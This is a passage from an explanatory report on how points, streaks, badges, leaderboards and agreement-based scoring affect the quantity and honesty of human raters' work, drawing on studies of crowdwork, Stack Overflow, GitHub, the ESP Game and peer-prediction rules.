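| 3.6p per correct word | Points, badges, leaderboard and a story | 10.38 |

The increase from points alone was small enough to be due to chance. All the game elements together roughly doubled the extra work, and payment per word multiplied it by twelve. When students were paid per word, the game elements added nothing. But at least half of the students in both paid groups reached the maximum number of rounds, so any further effect would have been hard to detect. Banuri and colleagues also found no statistically significant evidence that game elements work differently under the two kinds of pay.

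This experiment measured persistence. Every word had a right answer, and only correct words earned points or money, so a student gained nothing by typing rubbish. The points also grew with each correct word in a row and dropped back after a mistake. A project that gives a point for every comparison doesn't have this protection, so its organisers can't judge from this experiment whether the extra work would be any good.

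Studies of pay alone suggest that the size of a reward affects quality less than the rule for earning it. In two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, Mason and Watts found that higher pay increased the amount of work but not its quality. They attribute this to anchoring. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than people who were paid less. However, a quota, under which workers earn money only for completing a set amount, produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent payment for each piece.

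Paying for good work is another option, with mixed results. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports two experiments in which pay depended on performance. The size of the reward by itself changed neither quality nor effort, but raising or lowering it between tasks changed both. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found that bonuses for high-quality work improved quality on some tasks. Both schemes need some way of recognising good work, which a rating project often lacks.

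### A favourable review

A systematic review by Morschheuser and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion than Qrowdsmith did. According to Maddalena and colleagues, the review linked game rewards to more contributions, and more accurate ones, than money alone. However, the summary table in Maddalena and colleagues' paper lists the same work as an online experiment with 459 people. They also cite an experiment with 106 people in which game elements increased the number of submissions without affecting their quality.

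The conclusion about accuracy depends on what the underlying studies counted as quality, and the Eickhoff and Feyisetan experiments show how it can mislead. Both compared a game with an ordinary paid task and reported better quality at lower cost. But Eickhoff's advantage appeared only after pooling, and Feyisetan's advantage in matching known tags disappeared when fewer players saw each image. A tally of the published conclusions would show two successes for game rewards, even though on whether each person judged more carefully, the experiments found one decline and one unclear result.

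Pooling ratings is a good reason to use a game if the project wants an answer that most people would accept. Pooling is much less useful when the project wants each rater's own opinion or can afford only one or two ratings per item. Both may well be true of a project that trains a reward model on preference comparisons. Pooling many hasty votes also helps only if raters make different mistakes.

### Why the results differ

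Much of the disagreement comes from treating quite different scoring rules as "gamification".

| Experiment | What earned points | Comparison | How the researchers judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mekler (2013) | Each tag | Same task without points | Share of real words, number of emotional words |
| Mekler (2017) | Each tag | Same task without points | Two evaluators' scores |
| Eickhoff | Agreement with other players | A different, ordinary task | Match with official assessors |
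| Feyisetan | Images tagged, matches with known tags | An ordinary form with a fixed limit | Overlap with known tags, agreement |
| Qrowdsmith, game elements | Each photograph | Same task without game elements | Closeness to the true count |
| Qrowdsmith, offers | Eleven more photographs | The same workers before the offer | Closeness to the true count |
| Banuri | Each correct word | Same task without points | Only correct words counted |

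The fairest tests of a point per item are the two Mekler experiments and the Qrowdsmith comparison of groups with and without game elements. In all three, people did somewhat more work, and the researchers saw no clear change in its quality. The Qrowdsmith game elements also included levels, badges and a scoreboard, so its result can't be attributed to points alone. These findings are mildly reassuring, and they fit the older reviews of pay, which found that pay affected quantity more than quality.

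But these tests gave people little reason to game the points. The points had no cash value, and most people had no reputation to protect on a site they would use once. Mekler's volunteers couldn't gain by hurrying, and although the Qrowdsmith workers could, they were free to leave at any time, and those who disliked the task presumably did. In a pool where points lead to prizes, better-paid work or a place in the next project, raters would gain much more by rushing. The behaviour of the Qrowdsmith workers who took the 50p gives some idea of how they might respond.

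Checks on the answers also differed. Wordsmith rejected duplicates and words that weren't English, and it asked a simple question after every ten images to stop automated scripts. The decoding task rewarded only correct words. Mekler's tagging task accepted anything, but its users were volunteers helping with research, and almost all of them typed real words. Crowdworkers may be less obliging. In Eickhoff's ordinary paid task, which had no points, the researchers classed more than one submission in eight as cheating. A project can therefore have a serious problem with fabrication before it introduces a score. Without a comparison group, the people running it may wrongly blame the score and remove the points without stopping the cheating.

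All these tasks were also easier to check than a comparison of two chatbot answers. A photograph contains a definite number of cars, and even the mood of a painting can be given a rough score. Maddalena and colleagues expect game elements to be riskier in complicated work, where they may distract people. They also point out that agreement between workers doesn't show how careful an individual was when the task has no single correct answer.

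Finally, the experiments were short. Mekler's volunteers spent about 22 minutes on the 2017 study, and the students decoding words could continue for at most 28 minutes. Mekler and colleagues warn that game elements may work only while they are new. The extra output would then be temporary, but shortcuts could become more common, since raters who work on the same project for weeks would have time to discover which ones the system accepts.

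## Streaks, badges and leaderboards

When every item earns a point, all ratings are worth the same, but streaks, badges and leaderboards make some far more valuable than others. A single rating just before midnight can save a hundred-day streak, and the rating that reaches a badge's threshold earns the whole badge. On a leaderboard, ten more ratings can matter a lot to someone in second place and not at all to someone in fiftieth. Raters who want these rewards have a reason to change how much they work, when they work and which items they choose.

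### The end of GitHub's streak counters

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Until 2016, each programmer's public profile counted their current and longest runs of consecutive days with a contribution. GitHub removed both counters without warning on 19 May that year. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, treated the removal as a natural experiment, an outside change that lets researchers compare behaviour before and after. Programmers couldn't have prepared for it, so a sudden change in their habits probably came from losing the counters.

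The researchers collected more than 290 million contributions by 433,138 programmers and worked out the streak that each profile would have shown on each day. They needed each programmer's time zone to do this, because 8 p.m. on Monday in San Francisco is already Tuesday in GitHub's records. They therefore included only people whose location they could infer.

Long streaks became rarer. Of the streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 and lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% went on to pass 100 days, compared with 2.0% for the same weeks of 2017. Any other changes over that year could exaggerate the effect. But many of the 2016 streaks could only reach day 100 after the removal, which would make the effect look smaller. The timing is more persuasive, because one of the largest falls in streaks in three years came straight after the removal. Streaks also fell at holidays and during server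 outages, but they usually recovered, while the decline after the removal lasted.

In the study's streaks of 60 days or more, people made exactly one contribution on 36% of days in the year before the change and 32% in the year after. Towards the end of these streaks, the share was over 40% before and about 36% after. Moldon and colleagues suspect that people who logged on to make a single contribution for the sake of a streak rarely did useful work, but they didn't measure quality, and one contribution can be a solid day's programming. The share fell by only a few points, so most single-contribution days evidently had some other cause. Some pressure to appear every day remained, though, because profiles kept a coloured calendar of daily activity.

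The evidence on weekends is weaker. Over a full year, the share of work that programmers did at weekends fell from 21.88% to 21.79%, and from 24.33% to 23.99% among those with streaks of at least 20 days. A statistical model gave much larger drops, of about 10 percentage points when it covered one week on each side of the change and 2.4 points when it covered three. Because the estimate shrinks so quickly as weeks are added, it is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

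Programmers may also have kept up streaks because their friends did. Before the change, 38.6% of people with an eight-day streak had a mutual follower who had also achieved one, compared with 26.5% a year later. But streaks were rarer by then, and the later figure covered only the previous twelve months, so part of the drop would have happened anyway.

More than 1,600 of the programmers had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up within days of the website removing the counter. Others carried on, but many of those who reached day 100 stopped before day 105. A target can evidently keep people working only until they reach it, even when the website doesn't display their progress.

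In *A Dusting of Gamification* (Joel on Software), Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, calls gamification "a very weak force". Spolsky argues that nobody will learn French for the points in the language app Duolingo, but someone already learning might open the app every day to save a streak. The GitHub results are consistent with this, since the people in the study were programmers whether or not GitHub showed a streak counter. Rewarding streaks in a rating project should likewise get some raters to log on more regularly. But a rater who logs on only to save a streak needs to rate just one item, and has an incentive to pick a quick one.

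### Voting more as a badge gets closer

On Stack Overflow, programmers ask and answer questions and vote on each other's posts. The votes are a form of rating, because they determine which answers later visitors see first. The site awards badges for reaching set numbers of votes, and users can check how many they still need.

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, built a model of how such a badge should affect people. A user has a preferred mix of activities, p, which includes time spent away from the site. Before each action the user can choose a different mix, x, but departing from the preferred one has a cost. If a lists how many actions of each kind the user has taken so far, the value of being at that point is

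U(a) = Σ I_b(a)V_b + θ Σ xᵢ U(a + eᵢ) − ‖x − p‖²

The first term adds up the values V_b of the badges the user holds (I_b is 1 if the user has badge b and 0 otherwise). The second is the expected value of the user's position after the next action, where a + eᵢ means one more action of kind i, multiplied by θ, the chance that the user doesn't leave the site for good in the meantime. The last term is the penalty for departing from the preferred mix, the sum of the squared differences between x and p.

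To find the best behaviour, the researchers worked backwards from the badge. Once users have it, they have nothing more to gain, so they return to their preferred mix of actions. Changing their habits is most worthwhile when they are one action away from the badge. Further back, the badge influences them less because they might leave before earning it. In an example with a badge for 25 actions, the user does more and more of the rewarded action as the count approaches 25. The extra time comes partly from other activities on the site and partly from life outside it.

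Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010 showed a similar pattern. Anderson and colleagues looked at the Civic Duty badge, for 300 votes of any kind, and the Electorate badge, which mainly requires 600 votes on questions. For each badge, they averaged users' activity in the days before and after they earned it. Voting rose well before that day and then dropped almost immediately to near its earlier level. Before earning the Electorate badge, people also shifted some of their voting from answers to questions, although nothing suggests that the answers needed less attention.

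### A rise that partly isn't there

*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) shows that lining people up by the day they earned a badge can make the badge seem to have changed their behaviour when it didn't. Someone who ignores badges might cast 20 votes on a random half of days and none on the others, an average of 10 a day. They can only cast their 600th vote on a day when they vote, so a badge for 600 votes always arrives on a day with 20 votes. A chart of a thousand such people would show a spike on badge day.

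Hoernle and colleagues proved that for someone with steady habits and a distant badge, the expected number of votes on badge day is

E[P] + Var[P] / E[P]

where P is the number of votes on an ordinary day, E[P] its average and Var[P] its variance. In the example this is 10 + 100/10 = 20. The more irregular a person's habits, the larger the false spike.

The spike covers only badge day and the day before, so it can't explain a rise that lasts for weeks. To find out who was responding to the badge, the researchers fitted a model to 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. About 21% responded strongly, casting roughly 15 more votes a day than usual at the peak and almost stopping after they earned the badge. About 42% didn't respond at all, and the rest fell in between. In a survey of 70 users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part in the site,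 and only 13% of those who voted said they did so for a voting badge.

Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, also found that different types of user respond differently to badges, and that some of the biggest contributors ignore them. Still, winners of the Electorate badge were 0.18% of Stack Overflow's voters but cast 38.4% of all votes. If a rating pool is equally lopsided, a few badge hunters could supply a large share of its ratings in the weeks before they reach a threshold, and then stop rating.

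### Approving everything for a badge

These studies counted votes but did not measure whether the voters had read the posts. Stack Overflow's review queues, where members check new posts and proposed edits, provide more evidence on that. After the site introduced badges for completing set numbers of reviews, some members began to approve everything, and others called them "robo-reviewers". According to Meta Server Fault (2013), a discussion forum for one of Stack Overflow's sister sites, people complained of reviewers "clicking buttons as fast as they can just to get badges".

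The site responded with its own form of gold question, called an audit. Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?* explains how audits work. For most queues, the software picks an old post that the community has clearly judged, such as deleted spam or an answer with many votes in favour and none against. It hides the votes and asks the reviewer for a verdict. For proposed edits, it inserts random words into a post, so the edit might look useful at a glance but makes no sense. A reviewer who fails gets a warning, and repeated failures bring a suspension of several days or more. An audit counts towards the badge only if the reviewer passes it.

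According to an answer on Meta Stack Exchange (2014), the audits started about a month after the badges were introduced, and spam from that month that reviewers had approved and even voted up was still turning up. Once audits began, nearly everyone who had been gaming the system either stopped reviewing or started doing it properly. Some of those who had approved every edit came back from a ban as good reviewers. This is one well-placed person's impression and not a controlled study, but it is unusually direct evidence that people fabricated judgements for a reward with no cash value. It also suggests that many of them could do the job but hadn't been trying.

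The software chose audits based on other people's votes, so it sometimes picked a bad post that visitors had liked and then failed the reviewer who noticed the post was bad. One member failed for opening the list of reasons to close a question before deciding whether to close it. Another gave up reviewing after too many messages that felt condescending, and a third objected that the tests rewarded people for following the crowd. The site's advice was that anyone who spots a faulty audit is clearly paying attention, but this probably doesn't reassure a volunteer who has just received a warning.

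Reviewers could also learn to recognise the tests. One commenter on Meta Stack Exchange (2013) had made a game of guessing which reviews were audits and claimed to be right 70% of the time. In Meta Server Fault's *Why are review audits so slow?* (2014), users noticed that audits took longer to load. A moderator conceded that someone could click through reviews until one loaded slowly, pay attention to that one, and then carry on clicking. The moderator called the system flawed but marginally better than nothing.

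A different proposal, in Meta Stack Exchange's *First Post / Late Answer Robo-Review Solutions*, was for the badge to count only reviews in which the member took some action, because robo-reviewers tended to press "no action needed". That would have removed one shortcut but given members a reason to tinker with posts that were fine.

### Contests with only a few winners

Anyone who does enough work can earn a badge, but only a limited number of people can hold the top places on a leaderboard. Feyisetan and Simperl (2019), in *Beyond monetary incentives*, used competition for those places to get work done fast. In their contests, workers used Wordsmith, the labelling game from the earlier photograph experiments, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in Twitter posts. A hundred crowdworkers competed for 6 minutes and 20 seconds. Each saw a live ranking of the competitors just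 above and below them. Depending on the contest, the top one, five or ten workers received 10 cents each and everyone else received nothing.

| Who got paid | Names marked | Seconds per name |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no contest | 1,062 | 9.7 |
| Top worker | 1,322 | 4.7 |
| Top 5 | 1,502 | 4.7 |
| Top 10 | 1,886 | 4.8 |

Workers in the contests spent half as long on each name as workers in the version without a contest, and were less accurate. The scoring may have contributed, since any labelled post earned some points and one with the expected number of names earned five times as many. Workers lost no points for wrong answers, because deductions had driven many people away in early trials.

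The version without a contest came from an earlier study and had no time limit, so it isn't clear how much of the haste came from the ranking and how much from the time limit. The three contests are easier to compare with each other. Offering more prizes brought in more labels, mainly because more people stayed active. But in every contest at least 85% of workers stayed for almost the whole time, even when a hundred people competed for a single 10-cent prize. Some wrote on a forum that they were hooked. The money can hardly explain this, so workers seem to have valued rank itself.

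### Six months at IBM

The contests lasted only minutes, but *Experiments on Motivational Feedback for Crowdsourced Workers* (Lee, Dugan and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that ran inside IBM for six months, long enough for the novelty to wear off. Employees visiting an internal website could help work out which Twitter accounts belonged to their colleagues. They were unpaid, and 437 people identified at least one account.

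The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of seven displays. One had no feedback, and the other six showed the visitor's own total, everyone's combined total, or both. In the game versions, the personal total came with levels and the combined total came with a leaderboard. The researchers later checked all 4,154 identifications by hand. The last column of the table shows the number of correct identifications per participant.

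| Display | Identifications per person | Accuracy | Correct per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.0 | 75% | 4.5 |
| Own total | 4.5 | 64% | 2.8 |
| Group total | 2.4 | 32% | 0.8 |
| Both totals | 4.7 | 59% | 2.8 |
| Own total with levels | 11.6 | 89% | 10.3 |
| Group total with leaderboard | 20.7 | 86% | 17.7 |
| Levels and leaderboard | 14.5 | 60% | 8.8 |

People with either levels or a leaderboard did far more work than people with no feedback, and did it more accurately. Leaderboards did better here than in Mekler and colleagues' painting experiment, where output rose and quality stayed about the same. But when Lee and colleagues gave people both levels and a leaderboard, accuracy fell to 60%. They think this group began to play for the rewards and stopped caring about the task. One person who had cheated told the researchers that she hadn't looked at the task at all.

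The averages depend heavily on a few enthusiasts. Across the experiment, people who identified more than ten accounts were right 84% of the time, and everyone else only 39%. If a display keeps a few keen people busy, its group will therefore look accurate even if nobody becomes more careful. Similarly, a few cheats among the 61 people who had both levels and a leaderboard could account for much of that group's poor result. Unlike in the other groups, even the busiest members of this group were often wrong, so a project that trusted its top contributors would have relied on some of the least accurate people.

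Lee and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 79% with game elements and 56% without. The 56% excludes people who had no feedback, and including them raises it to 62%. The benefit of game elements is still sizeable, but part of the original gap came from plain totals, which seem to have reduced accuracy.

Levels had their largest effect on the first day, while the two groups with a leaderboard kept contributing and coming back over the following months, perhaps to see whether their rank had changed.

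### Life at the top and bottom of the table

A leaderboard's effect on people may depend on where they rank. Na and Han (2023), in *How leaderboard positions shape our motivation*, tested this by rigging the ranks. In their online experiment, 111 students at a South Korean university labelled pictures of rooms. They had ten seconds to click on objects in each picture and could then write words to describe it. Each click and each word earned a point, though a click took almost no thought. After each of five rounds, the students saw a table of ten players, which always placed half of the students first or second and the other half ninth or tenth.

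Students at the top of the leaderboard clicked more as the rounds went on, but they wrote no more words and spent less time writing. They protected their position with the easiest points available. Students at the bottom increased both their clicks and their words, working harder at the part of the task that needed thought. Their effort dipped in the last round, possibly because they had started to lose hope. A ranking that resets each day, such as the one the image company Midjourney used for its raters, might delay that loss of hope.

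Na and Han didn't check whether the words suited the pictures, and no group worked without a leaderboard. The leaders may have become bored, as anyone would by the fifth round, in which case the low ranks made the difference. Ranks in real projects also change. Someone who slips from first place may start trying again, and people who always come last can leave. Still, the result is awkward for projects that treat their top-ranked raters as their most careful, because the top-ranked people in the study had the least reason to do more than click.

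### Volunteers who want to get it right

Citizen science projects ask the public to help with research, often by labelling pictures. Volunteers usually join because they care about the subject, so the undermining effect is a particular risk. Feyisetan and Simperl note that EyeWire, a game that maps the brain's nerve cells, still regularly holds challenges to get more done and keep players interested.

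The effect of a leaderboard depends largely on whether the project can score the quality of the work. In Foldit, players fold a protein and a computer checks how good the resulting shape is. A high rank therefore means a good solution, and players can compete as hard as they like. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers classify galaxies by shape from photographs that often have no known answer. A leaderboard there would have to count classifications or agreement between volunteers, so a volunteer could rank high without getting the classifications right. *Getting it Right or Being Top Rank* (Ponti, Hillman and colleagues, 2018) examines how volunteers in these two projects discussed games and competition.

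The nature website iNaturalist has the same problem. Members upload photographs of plants and animals, and other members identify the species. A record generally becomes "research grade", which makes it available to scientists as a reliable sighting, when at least two people and more than two-thirds of those who identified it agree on the species. The site also ranks members by how many identifications they make. Agreeing with an existing identification takes one click and counts as much as working out a difficult species.

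On the site's forum, some users have argued that the rankings tempt people to click "agree" on species they can't recognise. That would be a serious problem, since one careless click can turn a single person's guess into a research-grade record. Others defend the rankings as harmless fun, or as a way to find someone who knows a particular group of beetles. Both sides may be right, because a long list of identifications can come from an expert or from someone who clicks "agree" carelessly. The debate is not evidence of how common careless agreement is. To find out, the site would need experts to recheck a sample of records and compare high-ranked members with everyone else.

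### Why an honest score can stop rewarding honesty

The problems so far come from scores that count the wrong thing, but a leaderboard can also undermine a score that works well on its own. The clearest case is forecasting, where people state the probability of an event and receive a score once the outcome is known.

A common rule gives each forecast a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p, the expected penalty is

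p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first part of the answer. The second part is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Now suppose only the forecaster with the lowest total penalty wins a prize. Ten people all believe, correctly, that each of several unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. Nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 70%, everyone ties, and a random draw gives each person a 10% chance of the prize. If the tenth says 80% instead, the penalty is 0.04 rather than 0.09 for an event that happens, and 0.64 rather than 0.49 for one that doesn't. The 80% forecast is worse on average, but in a contest with a single event it wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of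 the time.

| Tenth forecaster's report | Expected penalty per event | Chance of winning with 1 event | With 20 events | With 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.2100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 71% | 0.2101 | 70% | 42% | 46% |
| 80% | 0.2200 | 70% | 26% | 12% |

The exaggerator wins if the share of events that happen is above the midpoint between 70% and the reported figure. A longer contest makes a large exaggeration riskier, since the share will probably end up close to 70%, but it does nothing to discourage a small one. Someone who says 71% every time still wins nearly half of the contests, because they only need the share to be above 70.5%.

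Real forecasters don't all hold the same belief, so moving a report by one point will rarely be enough to overtake everyone. If others exaggerate too, a forecaster has to exaggerate more than they do. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about beating their rivals as well as about their own score. They showed that these forecasters generally shouldn't report their true beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule, and that competition pushes their reports towards the extremes.

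Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real forecasting schemes are contests of this kind, partly because one large prize is more enticing than many small payments. Their example is an annual contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball results. Each participant may enter two sets of predictions, so they can submit the same honest forecasts twice but change one game, giving one team a 100% chance of winning in the first entry and its opponent a 100% chance in the second. One of the two entries is then bound to gain on the other competitors.

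An organiser can keep the single prize and restore honesty by making the result a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning could be

1/n + (1/n) × (average penalty of the others − own penalty)

These chances always add up to one. A forecaster's chance now falls steadily as their own penalty rises, so forecasters again do best by being honest, which keeps their expected penalty low. In the example, the forecaster who says 80% would win 9.9% of the time instead of 10%. After one event, however, the best forecaster is only slightly more likely to win than the worst. Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which favours the best forecaster more strongly as the number of events grows.

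Competing for the top of a leaderboard can distort a rater's choice between two poems, as well as a reported probability. Suppose a project awards a point for each match with a known answer and gives a prize only to the leader. A rater who is two points behind near the end can't catch up by giving the same answers as the leader. Their best hope is to pick the poem the leader probably rejected, even when they also think it is worse. If the project paid every rater the same amount per match, they would have no reason to do this.

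## Points for agreeing with other raters

Few rating projects have an answer key, but nearly all can compare raters with one another. The simplest method gives a rater a point whenever their answer matches someone else's. This is inexpensive and works well when raters can agree only by looking carefully at the item, but often they can agree without looking. A rater who expects to be in the minority can also earn more points by giving the answer they expect from the majority instead of their own.

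### Two strangers and a picture

The best-known example is the ESP Game, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn put online in 2003 to collect labels for images, which software was then bad at recognising. The game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Neither can see what the other types. When both have typed the same word, they score points and the word becomes a label for the image. In an example from *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), one player tries "purse", "bag" and "brown", and the pair scores on "purse".

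In the ESP Game, each pair has two and a half minutes for 15 images. Every match earns the same number of points, with bonuses after five, ten and fifteen images, and a daily scoreboard lists the best players. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 people had played by July 2008 and had supplied more than 50 million labels. Google ran its own version, the Google Image Labeler.

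The labels were rarely wrong, but many were obvious. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) looked at about 14,500 labelled images. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man", and more than 10% of all labels were colours. A player who recognises an oak gains little by typing "oak", because the partner is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green".

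To get more variety, the game bans words that earlier pairs have agreed on for an image, and lists them on the screen. Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played with people using only this list and not the image. Given the banned words "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". In 205 games covering 1,335 images, it matched its human partner on 69% of the images, and on 81% of those with at least one banned word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the 230 images without banned words, so nearly all its matches were on images where the list gave it clues.

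The ban produced new labels, but each one added less information than the last. Robertson and colleagues estimated how predictable each label was from the ones before it. The chance of guessing the first label on an image was typically about 1 in 590, while the chance of guessing the fifth, given the other four, was about 1 in 180. Players thought of less predictable words the longer they typed, but the game seldom recorded those words because it stops at the first match.

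### Why the obvious word wins

Jain and Parkes used game theory to explain why players type obvious labels. In their model, each image has a list of relevant words, from common to rare. A player first decides how hard to think. With low effort, only common words come to mind, but with high effort, any word on the list might. The player then decides what order to type them in. All matches earn the same number of points and time is short, so both players want to match as early as possible.

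Jain and Parkes proved that thinking little and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by switching strategy alone. This holds for any pattern of word frequencies, unless every word is equally common. Low effort is even the best response to a partner who thinks hard but types common words first, because a rare word helps only if the partner has thought of it too. The model leaves out the effort of thinking, so players who find it tiring have a further reason to avoid it.

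Google tried to fix this by awarding 50 to 150 points for a match, with more for specific words. Even if "oak" earned three times as many points as "tree", it would be the better first guess only if the partner was more than a third as likely to type it as "tree". The points only loosely followed how rare the words were. When Robertson and colleagues compared a program that played for points with one that played for matches, the two chose the same first word 95% of the time.

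A bigger change could work in theory. Jain and Parkes showed that if players care only about how rare the matching word is, not about speed, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium. With word frequencies like those of English, thinking hard also becomes an equilibrium, as long as the points rise by a fixed amount from each word to the next rarest. The organiser would need to know the relevant words for each image in advance, so Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points after more people have played. Robertson and colleagues would instead base the points on how predictable a word is from the existing labels. "Red" would earn few points for an image already labelled "sunset" and "sky", but more for one labelled "face" and "nose".

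### Hiding an unusual opinion

A player who types "tree" for an oak gives a vague but true answer. In a preference comparison, however, points for agreement can lead raters to record the opposite of what they think.

Suppose a rater compares two poems, A and B, and earns a point if another rater, chosen at random, picks the same one. If the rater believes the other will pick A with probability q, choosing A earns q points on average and choosing B earns 1 − q, so the rater should choose A whenever q is above one half. Their own opinion matters only as a clue to what other people think. A rater with no other clue will report their opinion honestly, but one who has learned the pool's tastes will score more points by following them.

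For example, a rater might like plain, unrhymed poems in a pool that mostly likes rhyme. In each of 100 comparisons, 70% of the other raters pick one poem and 30% pick the other. The rater sincerely prefers the more popular poem 80 times and the less popular one 20 times.

| Strategy | Points from the 80 | Points from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 80 × 0.7 = 56 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 62 |
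| Always pick the likely favourite | 80 × 0.7 = 56 | 20 × 0.7 = 14 | 70 |

Hiding the unusual opinions raises the rater's score by about 13%, which could move them up several places on a leaderboard. If points depended on matching the majority's choice instead of one random person's, the rater would score 80 by reporting those opinions and 100 by hiding them.

Each person who hides a minority opinion reduces the points that others who hold it can expect for answering honestly. In a pool of 100 people split 70 to 30, an honest member of the minority matches a random colleague about 30% of the time. This falls to about 20% after ten of the 30 have switched, and to about 10% after another ten. If the rest follow, the data will show all 100 people preferring the majority's answer. The organisers can't recover the minority's opinions by collecting more ratings, because new raters who share them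 will have the same reason to hide them.

A rater who keeps missing factual errors that everyone else notices should probably lose points for low agreement. But a rater with different taste can get the same low score, because preference comparisons involve both facts and taste. The volunteer chatbot project OpenAssistant gave people points for other users' approval, which created a similar temptation to chase the score.

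### Choosing payments that favour honesty

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules designed to reward honesty by comparing raters' reports with each other, without known answers. The crudest version, called output agreement, gives a point for each match. More sophisticated versions use the fact that what one person sees is evidence about what others have seen.

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), used a Halloween story to explain the idea to participants in their experiment. A group of children visits one of two types of house, each equally likely, without knowing which type it is. One type gives out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks each child what they got, and pays them based on their own claim and another child's.

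| Child's claim | The other child claims M&M's | The other child claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A child with M&M's is probably at the second type of house, so there is a 59% chance that another child has M&M's too. If the others are honest, telling the truth earns an average of 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or about 92 cents, and lying earns 67 cents. A child with gummy bears expects 90 cents for the truth and 57 cents for a lie. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though the clown never sees the children's sweets.

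To choose the payments, the organiser has to know how likely each report is in each situation, and few rating projects know this. The scheme also has a second equilibrium, in which the children earn more and the clown learns nothing. They all say "M&M's", whatever they received, and each gets $1.50.

### What people did with the clown's money

Gao and colleagues tested this with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who played 861 games in groups of three or four. Each game lasted 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. They received $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. The researchers tried four sets of payments and designed two of them to make it harder or less profitable for everyone to give the same answer.

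| Payment rule | Games that settled into a fixed pattern of claims | Games that settled into honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pay if everyone claims M&M's | 46% (all M&M's) | 5% or fewer |
| Equally high pay if everyone makes the same claim | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| Highest pay for a three-to-one split | Under 5% | None |
| Very low pay if everyone makes the same claim | Under 2% | None |

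The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on a false pattern, but they didn't make players honest. Under the three-to-one rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated to work out. Players under the other three rules still earned more on average than they would have by being honest.

Another group of workers played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout, compared with only about 15% of workers under the first payment rule. These figures give a fairer comparison than the table, where a game counts as honest only if every player is. If the flat-pay workers had been put into random groups of three, all three members would have been honest in only about 30% of the groups.

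In the story, players could claim either sweet and nobody could check, so lying carried no stigma. Telling the truth also took no effort, unlike reading two long chatbot answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit work where honesty takes much more effort than strategy, and flat pay may not be enough to make anyone read carefully. But most of these players would have been honest without being paid for it, and the payments led them to be dishonest. A project that adds agreement points to a pool of willing volunteers runs the same risk.

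### Subtracting the agreement that comes from chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a scoring rule that removes the reward for giving every item the same answer. Each rater judges several items. Two raters gain a point if they agree on an item they have both judged, but lose one if one rater's answer to one item matches the other's answer to a different item. Raters who always give the same answer gain nothing overall, because they match as often on different items as on the same one. Raters who agree because they looked at the same thing should match more often on the same item, so they should gain points overall.

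If b is the shared item, p is an item from the first rater's list and q is a different item from the second rater's list, the score is

score = [r₁(b) = r₂(b)] − [r₁(p) = r₂(q)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two raters' answers, and each bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The expected score is the chance of matching on the same item minus the chance of matching on different ones.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, use a pattern of answers that might describe two people judging whether chatbot replies are rude. The two people agree on "fine" for 40% of replies, agree on "rude" for 30%, and disagree on the rest. Each says "fine" 55% of the time, so one person's answer on one reply matches the other's answer on a different reply with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.

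| What both raters do | Match, same item | Match, different items | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Always say "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Say the opposite of what they think | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |

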